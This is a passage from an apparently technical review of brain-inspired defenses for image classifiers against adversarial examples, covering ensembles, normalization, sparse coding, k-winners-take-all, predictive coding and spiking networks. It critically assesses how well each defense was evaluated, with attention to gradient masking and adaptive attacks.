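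### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

One defense in this family, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks at the full budget of 8/255. It was inspired by microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye movements that shift the image on the retina even when a person tries to keep their gaze still. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that the brain benefits from seeing many slightly different versions of the same object, and they gave a network several versions of an image at once.

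Their program makes copies of a 32-pixel-wide image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then enlarges the smaller ones back to 32. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. The network receives all four copies together as a 12-channel image.

The second component uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that an attack on the final layer barely affected what a simple classifier could read from earlier layers: a dog altered to look like a car still looked like a dog halfway through. They therefore attached a classifier to each layer and combined the answers using a rule called CrossMax:

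1. Subtract each classifier's highest score from all its scores, so that no single classifier dominates.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any classifier now gives it, so that no class wins because of one outlier.
3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score, or the median if the classifiers are equally good.

The table shows the published results, in percent, for a ResNet-152 under the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks at 8/255. The first three networks had no adversarial training.

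| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| With layers combined | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Best adversarially trained network | – | 73.7 | – | 42.7 |

The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 71.9 percent has a standard error of about four points. The combining rule was a bigger problem. In another experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied it to ten ordinary networks without retraining them. Accuracy at 4/255 was 22 percent with both subtractions, zero with the same subtractions in reverse order, and no higher than 4 percent with one or neither. Such a large effect from a change in the final arithmetic is reason to suspect that the attack's gradients were unreliable.

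The classifier supplying the third-highest score keeps changing as the attacker tries to raise that score, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw as an advantage. But each gradient step may therefore target a classifier that no longer supplies the score after the step, so an attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

Later that year, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić et al., 2024) reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defenses. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented a mistake in the team's code.

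The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, measured from the previous round's image instead of the original. Fort found total changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255. Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake. One extra line of code comparing the final image with the original would have caught it.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and published a new version, which is the evaluation mentioned earlier that removed CrossMax to find useful gradients. The strongest correctly bounded attack reduced accuracy from 61.8 to 10.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9 to 13.6 percent on CIFAR-100. They used 100 test images, so each final figure has a standard error of about three points, which is too small to change the conclusion that most of the reported robustness came from gradient masking.

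In a reply written before the corrected results, Fort objected that the team had attacked a weaker demonstration model. He said that a stronger model, which combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack. Nobody has shown that the corrected attack would work as well against the stronger model. Still, an accuracy near 20 percent would be less than half of what the original paper reported, and well below the 42.7 percent of the best adversarially trained network.

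Fort also questioned the benchmark. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled his network, a house it classified as a road and a sea it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the network, and Fort argued that such cases should not count as failures. Two examples are weak evidence of how often this happens, although Bartoldson and colleagues also found attacked CIFAR-10 images that people could no longer recognize. But ambiguous images cannot explain a drop to 10.9 percent, because the best adversarially trained network still classifies 73.7 percent of attacked images correctly on the same benchmark.

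## Adding inhibition, normalization and sparse coding

Foveated sampling changes the input to a network's units, but each unit still responds independently of the others. In the visual system, activity in one neuron lowers the responses of others, often through inhibitory connections within a layer. Engineers have imitated this by dividing each unit's response by the activity around it, by letting units with similar filters suppress one another, and by keeping a layer's strongest responses and setting the rest to zero.

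### Dividing and subtracting

Divisive normalization is a standard model of how neurons in early vision adjust to contrast, and the contrast step in EVNets is one version of it. A common form is

$$r_i = \frac{d_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j d_j^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit's drive, the response it would give on its own. The sum covers a pool of units that includes unit $i$, and $\sigma$ keeps the denominator above zero.

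If three units have drives of 6, 3 and 2 and $\sigma$ is 1, the squared drives add up to 49, so the denominator is 50 and the responses are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.08. Doubling the image's contrast doubles the drives but barely changes the responses, which become 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08. Raising only the third drive, from 2 to 6, lowers the first unit's response from 0.72 to 0.44.

A perturbation that scales all the drives together therefore has little effect, at least when the drives are strong, but an attacker can still change their proportions. Normalization also gives weak inputs more influence than they would otherwise have. For example, cutting all three drives to a tenth only cuts the first response to a third. Normalization could therefore increase the effect of a faint perturbation in a flat, gray part of a picture.

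In *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, Cirincione and colleagues (2022) added a normalization layer to the V1 stage of VOneNet. The new network kept 99 percent of the standard network's clean accuracy and improved on it by a relative 18 percent on common corruptions. These results don't cover adversarial attacks. The 18 percent gain seems to include the benefit of the V1 filters. In the small-image tests by Piper and colleagues, a V1 stage alone gave a relative gain of 10.3 percent, so normalization may account for less than half of the improvement if the two set-ups are comparable.

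Push-pull inhibition subtracts instead of dividing. A simple cell in V1 that responds to a light bar receives inhibition when a dark bar appears in the same place. A network layer can copy this with two filters:

$$r = \max(0,\; w_{\text{push}} * x) - \alpha\,\max(0,\; w_{\text{pull}} * x)$$

The pull filter is an enlarged copy of the push filter with light and dark reversed, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the inhibition. A clean edge excites the push filter but hardly affects the pull filter. Random noise often excites both, so subtracting the pull response from the push response removes part of the noise. But an attacker can choose a pattern that excites only one of them.

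Work on push-pull layers has mostly dealt with damaged images. *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports better accuracy on noisy images with no loss on the originals, and *Visual response inhibition for increased robustness of convolutional networks to distribution shifts* extends the idea to blur and digital distortions. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) also measured robustness to random pixel noise. Its fixed rule, adapted from the cellular automaton Game of Life, raises or lowers each unit's output according to the average activity of its eight neighbors in the layer's input. The rule improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it somewhat on clean ones.

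### Sparse coding

Sparse coding describes an image as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For an image $s$, it looks for the activities $a$ that minimize

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left\|s - \Phi a\right\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

Each column of $\Phi$ is one feature, a small pattern of pixels, so $\Phi a$ is the reconstructed image. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

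The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) finds these activities with a network of mutually inhibiting units. Each unit has an internal state $u_k$, comparable to a neuron's membrane voltage, and becomes active only when the state exceeds $\lambda$:

$$\tau\,\dot u_k = b_k - u_k - \sum_{n \neq k} G_{kn}\,a_n \qquad\qquad a_k = \max(0,\; u_k - \lambda)$$

The input $b_k$ measures how well feature $k$ matches the image, $G_{kn}$ measures how much features $k$ and $n$ overlap, and $\tau$ sets the speed of change. An active unit therefore suppresses other units in proportion to how much their features overlap with its own.

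Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.8, the threshold $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the image is exactly the first feature. Their units then receive inputs of 1 and 0.8. With a threshold but no competition, their activities would be 0.9 and 0.7. In the LCA, the first unit settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. That leaves the second with 0.08, which is below the threshold, so its activity is 0.

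Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) argue geometrically in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* that such competition should hinder an attack. Their argument concerns a unit's iso-response surface, the set of all images that produce the same response from it.

1. An ordinary unit's response depends only on how well the image matches its feature. Adding any pattern perpendicular to the feature leaves the response unchanged, so the iso-response surface is flat.
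2. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. An attack that tries to raise the unit's activity therefore adds the feature's pattern to the image and can leave everything else in the picture alone.
3. In an LCA, other units respond to the rest of the picture and inhibit the target unit. The surface bends outward, away from the origin, and forms something like an irregular cone around the feature.
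4. To follow the gradient, the attack has to turn toward the feature, which means removing competing content as well as adding the pattern. The perturbation should be larger and look more like the class the attacker wants.

In the two-unit example, suppose we add a pattern of length 0.5 that is perpendicular to the first feature but points partly toward the second. An ordinary first unit stays at 0.9. In the LCA, the first unit drops to 0.28 because the second unit rises from zero to 0.78 and inhibits it.

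Curvature makes one unit harder to excite, but that does not mean the whole layer's output is harder to alter. In the same example, the second unit would have risen only from 0.7 to 1.0 without competition. Competition makes the LCA respond more strongly to changes that separate two similar features, and an attacker can look for such changes.

Paiton and colleagues measured the surfaces of 100 units in 600 planes each and found the predicted outward curve in nearly all the planes that matter for real images. They then compared small networks with and without an LCA as the first layer, on MNIST digits and grayscale CIFAR-10 images. Both versions had the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and calibrated confidence. The attack changed each image along the gradient toward a random wrong class until the network was 90 percent confident in that class. In all but one comparison,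 this took a larger change on average for the LCA network, although the advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers.

The attack had no limit on perturbation size, so the experiment gives no robust accuracy to compare with other defenses. It also measured the distance to a confident error, whereas a standard robustness test counts the first error. Paiton and colleagues expected a single LCA layer to help less with deeper classifiers and more complicated images.

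### Attacking a layer that settles

An LCA layer computes its output through many small updates, and an attacker needs a gradient through all of them. The attacker can compute this gradient exactly in two ways, or use a substitute that takes less computation.

*Unrolling* treats each update as another layer. If the LCA runs for 100 updates, the attacker backpropagates through 100 copies of the same computation. This gives the true gradient of what the network computed but uses a lot of memory.

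An *implicit gradient* skips the path and uses only the final state. If the layer has settled at activities $a^*$ that no longer change under its update rule $F$, then $a^* = F(a^*, x)$. Differentiating both sides and solving gives

$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial x} = \left(I - \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

Software usually solves this equation approximately, with another iterative procedure. The formula holds only if the layer has settled, so an attacker should check that further updates do not change the activities.

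A *transfer attack* avoids the loop by computing the perturbation on a different network, or on the same network without the settling layer. It takes little compute but is weak.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) used both kinds of exact attack on networks whose output is a settled state. The approximate solver for the implicit gradient ran for 7 iterations by default. Fewer iterations weakened the attack, and raising the number to 20 lowered the network's accuracy by about another 1 percent. A tester can check an attack on an LCA the same way, by adding iterations until accuracy stops falling.

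Early tests of sparse coding relied on transfer attacks. *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) used images made to fool other networks. Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) proposed rebuilding each image from its sparse code before classifying it. In a talk on later work, Teti pointed out that the attacks on such front ends were designed with little or no knowledge of the sparse coding layer.

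Teti and colleagues (2022) filled that gap for convolutional networks in *LCANets* by putting an LCA at the front of ordinary ResNets. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images and video clips of human actions. The networks had competitive clean accuracy and significantly higher accuracy on corrupted images than standard networks, and they held up well against a black-box attack that queried them repeatedly. But they were "not very robust" to PGD with full knowledge of the sparse coding layer, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

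Teti and colleagues found that combining the layer with adversarial training improved accuracy on both corrupted and attacked images. The layer adds computation because every image needs its own round of updates. *WARP-LCA* (2024) presents a faster version of the algorithm, and *LCANets++* (2023) places LCA layers at several depths of an audio network and reports fewer errors under attack.

### Holding correlations fixed

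Another settling layer starts from the observation that correlations between neurons change little over long periods. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*, trained a layer to predict each unit's activity from all the others. When the network processes an image, 16 gradient steps adjust the activities $a$ to reduce

$$\left\|a - \phi(W_g a + b_g)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda\left\|x - W_h a - b_h\right\|_2^2$$

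where $\phi$ sets negative values to zero. The first term is small when the activities fit the learned pattern. The second keeps them informative about the layer's input $x$, since otherwise all-zero activity could be a solution. An attacker should then be unable to push the units into arbitrary combinations.

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by networks trained without adversarial examples. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 is about 13/255.

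| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary network | Fixed covariability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| MNIST | 0.10 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The gains are modest. The paper states that the new layer did better at every perturbation size, but it did not on MNIST at 0.05. The paper also claims an average gain of 6 points on MNIST, but the accuracies it lists show a gain of about 1.5 points. After adversarial training, the ordinary network did better on both image datasets at 0.3, the perturbation size used in training.

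Shah and Raj also varied the number of settling steps on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy under attack at 0.05 was about 36 percent with one to four steps, 40 percent with eight and 49 percent with 16. They read this as evidence that more consistent activity is more robust. But a longer loop can also make gradients less useful to an attacker, and they do not state whether the attack followed gradients through all 16 steps. They call the attack AutoAttack in one place and AutoPGD in others. This matters because only AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradients. Running a gradient-free attack at each number of steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

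### The case of k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) rule keeps the $k$ largest responses in a layer and sets all others to zero. With $k = 2$, responses of 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00 become 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. Raising the last response by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, which is the stability a defender wants. But raising the third by only 0.02 gives 5.00, 0, 3.02 and 0, so two outputs change by about 3.

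Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, built their defense on these jumps. They expected to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to eliminate them. While the set of winners stays the same, a k-WTA network is a linear function of the image with a well-defined gradient. When the winners change, the network jumps to a different linear function. They proved that in wider layers a smaller change to the input can change the winners, and showed that keeping fewer winners makes the jumps larger.

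They argued that training still works because a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few images at a time, and summing the loss over many images smooths out the effect. An attacker works on one image and gets no such smoothing. They also doubted that an attacker could use BPDA, since it would need a smooth substitute in every layer and the errors would accumulate.

The original tests used CIFAR-10 attacks at about 8/255 on a ResNet-18 with k-WTA in place of the usual ReLU units, keeping the top 10 percent of responses in each layer. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the released networks at the same perturbation limit. The third column below gives the lowest accuracy in the original tests.

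| Training and activation | Clean | Original attacks | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | – |
| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, where the original tests had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss close to an unaltered image, they saw a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1 percent.

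This defeats PGD because the gradient of a k-WTA network is accurate near the current input but misleading farther away. It is like the slope of a single step on a staircase that climbs even though each step tilts slightly downward.

The remedy is to compare points that are many steps apart. Finite differences do this by evaluating the loss on both sides of the image, in many random directions $\delta_j$:

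$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \left[L(f(x+\delta_j), y) - L(f(x-\delta_j), y)\right]$$

This estimates the slope of a smoothed version of the loss and needs no gradient from the network. Tramèr and colleagues describe their approach this way, but their printed formula averages the gradients at the shifted points, which would leave out the jumps. They drew 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255 for each of 100 steps, or two million per image.

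The original paper's black-box test appeared to rule out gradient masking, but it relied on failed transfer, which is weak evidence even between networks with the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues had transferred images from independently trained networks and found them less effective than white-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) makes the related criticism that this test did not let the attacker query the defense.

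The last row of the table shows the worst result. An adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6 percent accuracy in the original tests, while the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network fell to almost zero. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds real weaknesses. PGD could not find them in the k-WTA network, so the network never learned to resist them.

A related defense divides each layer into small groups and keeps one unit active in each group, chosen at random with a bias toward the strongest. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that accuracy under PGD improved by up to two orders of magnitude, and its comparison with a non-random version suggests that much of the gain came from the randomness. Such a network has noisy gradients as well as the jumps of k-WTA, so a convincing test would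 need both EOT and finite differences over a wide neighborhood.

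## Adding feedback and predictive coding

Inhibition acts within a layer, but the cortex also has feedback connections, which run from later areas back to earlier ones. Ordinary convolutional networks lack these too and classify a picture in a single forward pass. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people need this feedback to recognize difficult images, and that altered images can fool people when the feedback has no time to act. A network with feedback might use its first interpretation of a picture to find and remove details that don't fit.

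### Predicting the layer below

Predictive coding is a theory of what the backward connections do. Each area predicts the activity of the area below it, and the brain uses the difference between the prediction and the actual activity to correct both. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known model in 1999.

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added predictive coding to two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. They left the original weights alone and gave each block of layers a decoder, which learned to reconstruct the activity of the block below from clean pictures. An image first passes through the network as usual. Each block then updates its activity over a series of timesteps:

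$$e_n(t+1) = \beta_n W^f e_{n-1}(t+1) + (1-\beta_n-\lambda_n)\,e_n(t) + \lambda_n d_n(t) - \alpha_n \nabla E_{n-1}(t)$$

- $e_n(t)$ is the activity of block $n$ at timestep $t$, and $e_0$ is the image, which stays the same throughout.
- $\beta_n W^f e_{n-1}$ is the forward drive. $W^f$ stands for the network's original weights, and $\beta_n$ sets how much the drive counts.
- $(1-\beta_n-\lambda_n)\,e_n(t)$ is memory, the share of its old activity that the block keeps.
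- $\lambda_n d_n$ is the feedback. The block above predicts that block $n$ should have activity $d_n = W^b e_{n+1}$, where $W^b$ are the decoder's weights.
- $\alpha_n \nabla E_{n-1}$ is the error correction. $E_{n-1}$ is the mean squared difference between the activity of the block below and block $n$'s prediction of it. Moving against its gradient changes block $n$ so that it predicts better.

In the attack tests, $\beta$ was 0.8, $\lambda$ was 0.1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01, which left 0.1 for memory. Suppose a unit's activity should be 1, but a perturbation has raised its forward drive to 2, while the block above still predicts 1. Leaving out the small error correction, the unit goes from 2 to 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 after one timestep and 1.89 after two, then settles at 1.889. Feedback has removed one ninth of the perturbation's effect, and more timesteps won't remove any more,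 because the perturbed image drives the unit again at every step.

Four of VGG16's five blocks receive feedback. Perfect predictions for all four would reduce the effect of a perturbation by about 38 percent, according to a rough estimate that treats the network as linear. Real predictions are less accurate because the higher blocks that make them also respond to the perturbed image. Choksi and colleagues found that training was more stable when they added a separate forward drive, which Rao and Ballard's model lacks.

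### What the Predify tests measured

The gains against random noise were small. With the strongest noise in the accuracy tests, 15 timesteps raised VGG16's accuracy from 5.6 to 7.1 percent and EfficientNet-B0's from 17.0 to 23.6 percent. On clean images, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The network's reconstruction moved toward the clean image, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. At the same noise level, the squared error fell by 6 percent in VGG16 and by less than 1 percent in EfficientNet-B0.

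Choksi and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly at every timestep, trying to make it assign each one to a particular wrong class. They used two attacks related to PGD, one with an L-infinity budget and one with an L2 budget, and tried a third, which uses only the network's decisions, on 100 pictures. On average, attacks succeeded less often at later timesteps, with some reversals. The paper plots success rates but doesn't give robust accuracy at a standard budget. It describes the gain as a slight increase in the perturbation needed to fool the network. Choksi and colleagues used no adversarial training, and they say their networks remain far from the best defenses.

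They do not state clearly whether the attacks followed gradients through all the timesteps. Gradients can vanish over a long loop, and Predify's memory term shrinks them tenfold per step. But the image is also fed in again at the last timestep, and the gradient along that path keeps 0.8 of its strength in each block, or about a third over five blocks. A competent attack should therefore find a usable gradient. The decision-based attack, though small, also suggests some real gain in robustness.

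The best settings also depend on the type and amount of noise. With ResNets, the researchers could always find settings that helped against a given type of noise, but they struggled to find a single set that worked for all types. Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues, in *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, likewise found that networks relied more on top-down predictions as the noise increased. A defender can't tune the settings for each attack because they don't know in advance what an attacker will do.

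### Guessing the label and rebuilding the features

Huang and colleagues gave feedback a larger role. Their network, CNN-F, alternates between predicting the label and reconstructing the features that label would produce. This loop is meant to make the label, the features and a record of which units were active consistent with one another, but it runs for a fixed number of iterations, and the authors used very few.

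Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a shirt so that "coat" narrowly beats "shirt."

1. The first few layers turn the picture into features $h$, which carry the perturbation with them.
2. The remaining layers score every class, with "coat" on top. The network also records which units were active and which position won in each pooling step.
3. The network runs backward from the scores, using the same weights in reverse, and generates features $g$. It starts from all the scores instead of just the winning label, so the reconstruction contains some shirt as well as coat.
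4. It moves the features a little toward the reconstruction, $h \leftarrow h + \eta(g - h)$, and makes similar corrections in later layers.
5. It classifies the corrected features. If "shirt" has gained, the next reconstruction will contain more shirt, and the loop continues from step 3.

The perturbation should disappear in steps 3 and 4. The network learned to generate features of real clothes, so a pattern that belongs to neither a shirt nor a coat should be missing from the reconstruction. This process cleans the features but doesn't change the pixels.

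If the first guess is confidently but wrongly "coat," the network reconstructs a coat, and the feedback strengthens the error. An attacker who knows about the loop can search for a perturbation that causes this. The correction is also small. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, $\eta$ was 0.1 and the network ran for two iterations, so 81 percent of the final features $h$ still came directly from the perturbed picture.

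On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing, CNN-F resisted FGSM and 40-step PGD better than an ordinary network, without adversarial training. Training with more iterations increased its robustness further, and a network trained with five iterations corrected some of its wrong predictions as it iterated. These results come from a network with only two convolutional layers.

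### Attacking the first pass or the whole loop

For harder tests, Huang and colleagues combined feedback with adversarial training. They generated the adversarial training images with seven steps of PGD against the first pass only. At test time, they attacked either the output of the first pass or the final output. To attack the final output, they followed gradients through every iteration. They also used SPSA, a finite-difference attack like the one that broke k-winners-take-all, and images made to fool the ordinary network. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly, averaged over three training runs, with all attacks at 8/255.

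| Attack | Ordinary network | CNN-F, last guess | CNN-F, average of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| PGD, first pass | 42.3 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| PGD, whole loop | 42.3 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.6 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| SPSA, whole loop | 66.6 | 51.5 | 58.8 |
| Transferred images | – | 66.2 | 67.1 |

Feedback raised robust accuracy from 42.3 to 48.9 percent under the most damaging attack on each network. On Fashion-MNIST, with one iteration and a much larger budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), it raised robust accuracy from 77.1 percent to between 78.3 and 79.6 percent.

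There are good reasons to doubt the CIFAR-10 gain. An attack on the whole loop targets the network's final output, so it should do at least as much damage as an attack on the first pass, but it did less. In one variant, accuracy was 68.8 percent under PGD through the whole loop and 44.6 percent under PGD on the first pass alone. Huang and colleagues explain that the unrolled network is several times deeper and that its units have no exact gradient. In CNN-F, a unit whose forward input is 3 outputs 3 if its feedback is slightly positive and 0 if it is slightly negative, and the attacker's gradient misses that jump. This explains why the attack was weak but doesn't show that the network is robust.

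The SPSA results support the same conclusion. Against the ordinary network, SPSA did far less damage than PGD. Against the whole CNN-F loop, it did nearly as much damage as PGD and left CNN-F 15 points below the ordinary network under the same attack. Either CNN-F is unusually vulnerable to SPSA, or PGD was underperforming and a better gradient attack would lower the 48.9 percent considerably. Huang and colleagues also did not combine their attacks image by image. The 48.9 percent is the score under the strongest single attack, so the share of images classified correctly under every attack must be the same or lower.

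A proper test would unroll the loop and use BPDA for the switches. It would also attack the guesses from all iterations jointly, because if an image fools every iteration, the feedback has no correct guess to use. Finite differences on the final output, with many more samples, would show whether the gradients are reliable.

### Feedback or just more computation

CNN-F reuses its weights in both directions, so it has about as many as the ordinary network, but its two iterations take three forward passes and two backward ones, or roughly five times the computation. Its adversarial training also used a different loss, which included clean images as well as attacked ones and pulled the features reconstructed from an attacked image toward those of the clean original. An ordinary network might also benefit from such a loss. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the extra computation and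 the different loss from the effect of feedback.

Neither CNN-F nor Predify was compared under attack with a feedforward network that used equal computation. The closest comparison is of clean accuracy. In 2018, Wen and colleagues reported that a predictive coding network beat its feedforward counterpart on CIFAR-100, with accuracy rising from about 60 percent with no feedback cycles to over 70 percent with six. Choksi and colleagues reran the code and found that small changes to the learning rate raised the feedforward network's accuracy to 70 percent. Adding normalization layers raised it to 72 percent, level with the predictive coding network, which the same layers did not help as much.

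They also found that the apparent improvement over cycles came from seven separate networks, each tested only at the cycle it was trained for. A single network performed at chance in the early cycles, and its total reconstruction error grew over time, although predictive coding requires it to fall. Feedback had appeared to help because the baseline was badly tuned.

Anyone who builds a feedback defense needs at least two controls: a deeper or wider feedforward network that takes as long to run, and a network with the same loop but random feedback weights. If the second control is equally robust, the predictions aren't contributing to the defense's robustness.

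### Cleaning the image first, and newer work

A predictive coding network can also clean a classifier's input. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) let such a network alter each attacked image until the network's prediction errors settled, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. On MNIST digits, this corrected 81 percent of the images that had fooled a fully connected classifier and 84 percent of those that had fooled a convolutional one.

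The attacks targeted the classifier alone and ignored the cleaning step. The digits were also limited to those the predictive coding network could already classify. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified only 22.6 percent of test images, so it is hard to see how it could reliably restore the others.

The wider record of defenses that run an optimization at test time is discouraging. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a range of them with carefully chosen attacks. None was significantly better than a fixed network, some weakened the network they were protecting, and all required extra computation.

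Few predictive coding defenses from 2025 and 2026 seem to have been tested against an adaptive attack. *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025) adds predictive feedback to a network that labels each pixel. It reports gains when images are noisy or training data are scarce, but neither condition involves an attacker.

Generative classifiers share this idea but don't necessarily have a feedback loop. They estimate how well each class would explain the image and choose the best one. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains one on clean CIFAR images and tests it with PGD attacks. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), classifiers built from diffusion models have also shown adversarial robustness, but the competitive entries on RobustBench, the public ranking of robust networks, still rely on adversarial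 training.

The recent *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* uses the oscillating units mentioned earlier. Each unit is a point on a circle. Over three steps per layer, its neighbors pull it toward a common direction while the image pulls it toward a direction specific to that unit. "Predictive" refers to the pretraining, in which the network learns to predict its response to one altered version of a picture from its response to another. Unlike in predictive coding, no layer predicts the activity of the layer below.

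The network, which combines oscillating units with pretraining, kept 76.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. It was tested against the randomized version of AutoAttack, with a perturbation size of 8/255 and 20 noise draws per step. Oscillating units without the pretraining reached 65.0 percent, and an ordinary ResNet-50 with the pretraining reached 0.2 percent.

But images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy to 70.6 percent, a warning sign of gradient masking, and the paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks might lower it further. When the units moved on a sphere in four dimensions instead of a circle, accuracy under attack fell to 0.03 percent, while clean accuracy rose from 86.8 to 92.1 percent. The paper suggests that the circle keeps the units synchronized, leaving no room for a perturbation to act. But the circle may only make the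 gradients less useful for finding attacks. An easy test would be to compute perturbations on the four-dimensional version, where the attack clearly works, and apply them to the circular version.

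## Using spiking neurons

Units in spiking neural networks send each other all-or-nothing spikes instead of the ordinary numbers used in the networks described so far. Engineers build spiking networks mainly because they can run on chips that use little energy. Several groups have also claimed that spiking makes networks harder to attack, since a small change to an image often fails to add or remove a spike. But the all-or-nothing step also has no usable gradient for an attack to follow, so a spiking network can appear robust only because the attack is weak.

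### From input to spike

Most of these networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Its internal state $u$, comparable to a membrane voltage, leaks away while new input adds to it:

$$u(t) = \lambda\,u(t-1) + I(t) \qquad\qquad s(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(t) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $I(t)$ is the weighted input at time step $t$, $\lambda$ is the fraction of its voltage the neuron keeps at each step, and $\theta$ is the threshold for a spike ($s(t)=1$). After a spike, the voltage returns to zero or, in some versions, drops by $\theta$. With $\lambda = 1$, there is no leak.

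Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the neuron receives an input of 0.3 at every step. Its voltage climbs from 0.30 to 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, so it fires at the fourth step and resets. With an input of 0.09 it never fires, because the voltage levels off at 0.9.

Any steady input between about 0.291 and 0.369 makes this neuron fire every fourth step. An attacker who raises the input from 0.30 to 0.36 does not change the firing, but lowering it to 0.29 delays the spike to the fifth step. The response is flat in places and jumps in others, as in k-winners-take-all.

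The network also needs a way to turn pixels into input. Direct encoding presents the same image at every time step. Poisson encoding makes each pixel fire at random, with a probability equal to its brightness, so a pixel value of 0.5 produces a spike on about half the steps.

In rate coding, neurons convey information through their firing rate, the number of spikes divided by the number of time steps. Over four steps, a neuron's rate can take only five values, so the network resembles an ordinary one with coarsely rounded activity. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested whether spike timing also mattered by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's spikes. No CIFAR-10 network lost a full percentage point of accuracy. Even on recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness over time, accuracy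 fell only from 77.0 to 75.4 percent.

### A stand-in for the missing gradient

The spike function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope is infinite. Training and attacks therefore both rely on the surrogate gradients mentioned earlier, which replace this slope on the backward pass only, as in BPDA. A common choice comes from the arctangent function:

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}, \qquad x = u - \theta$$

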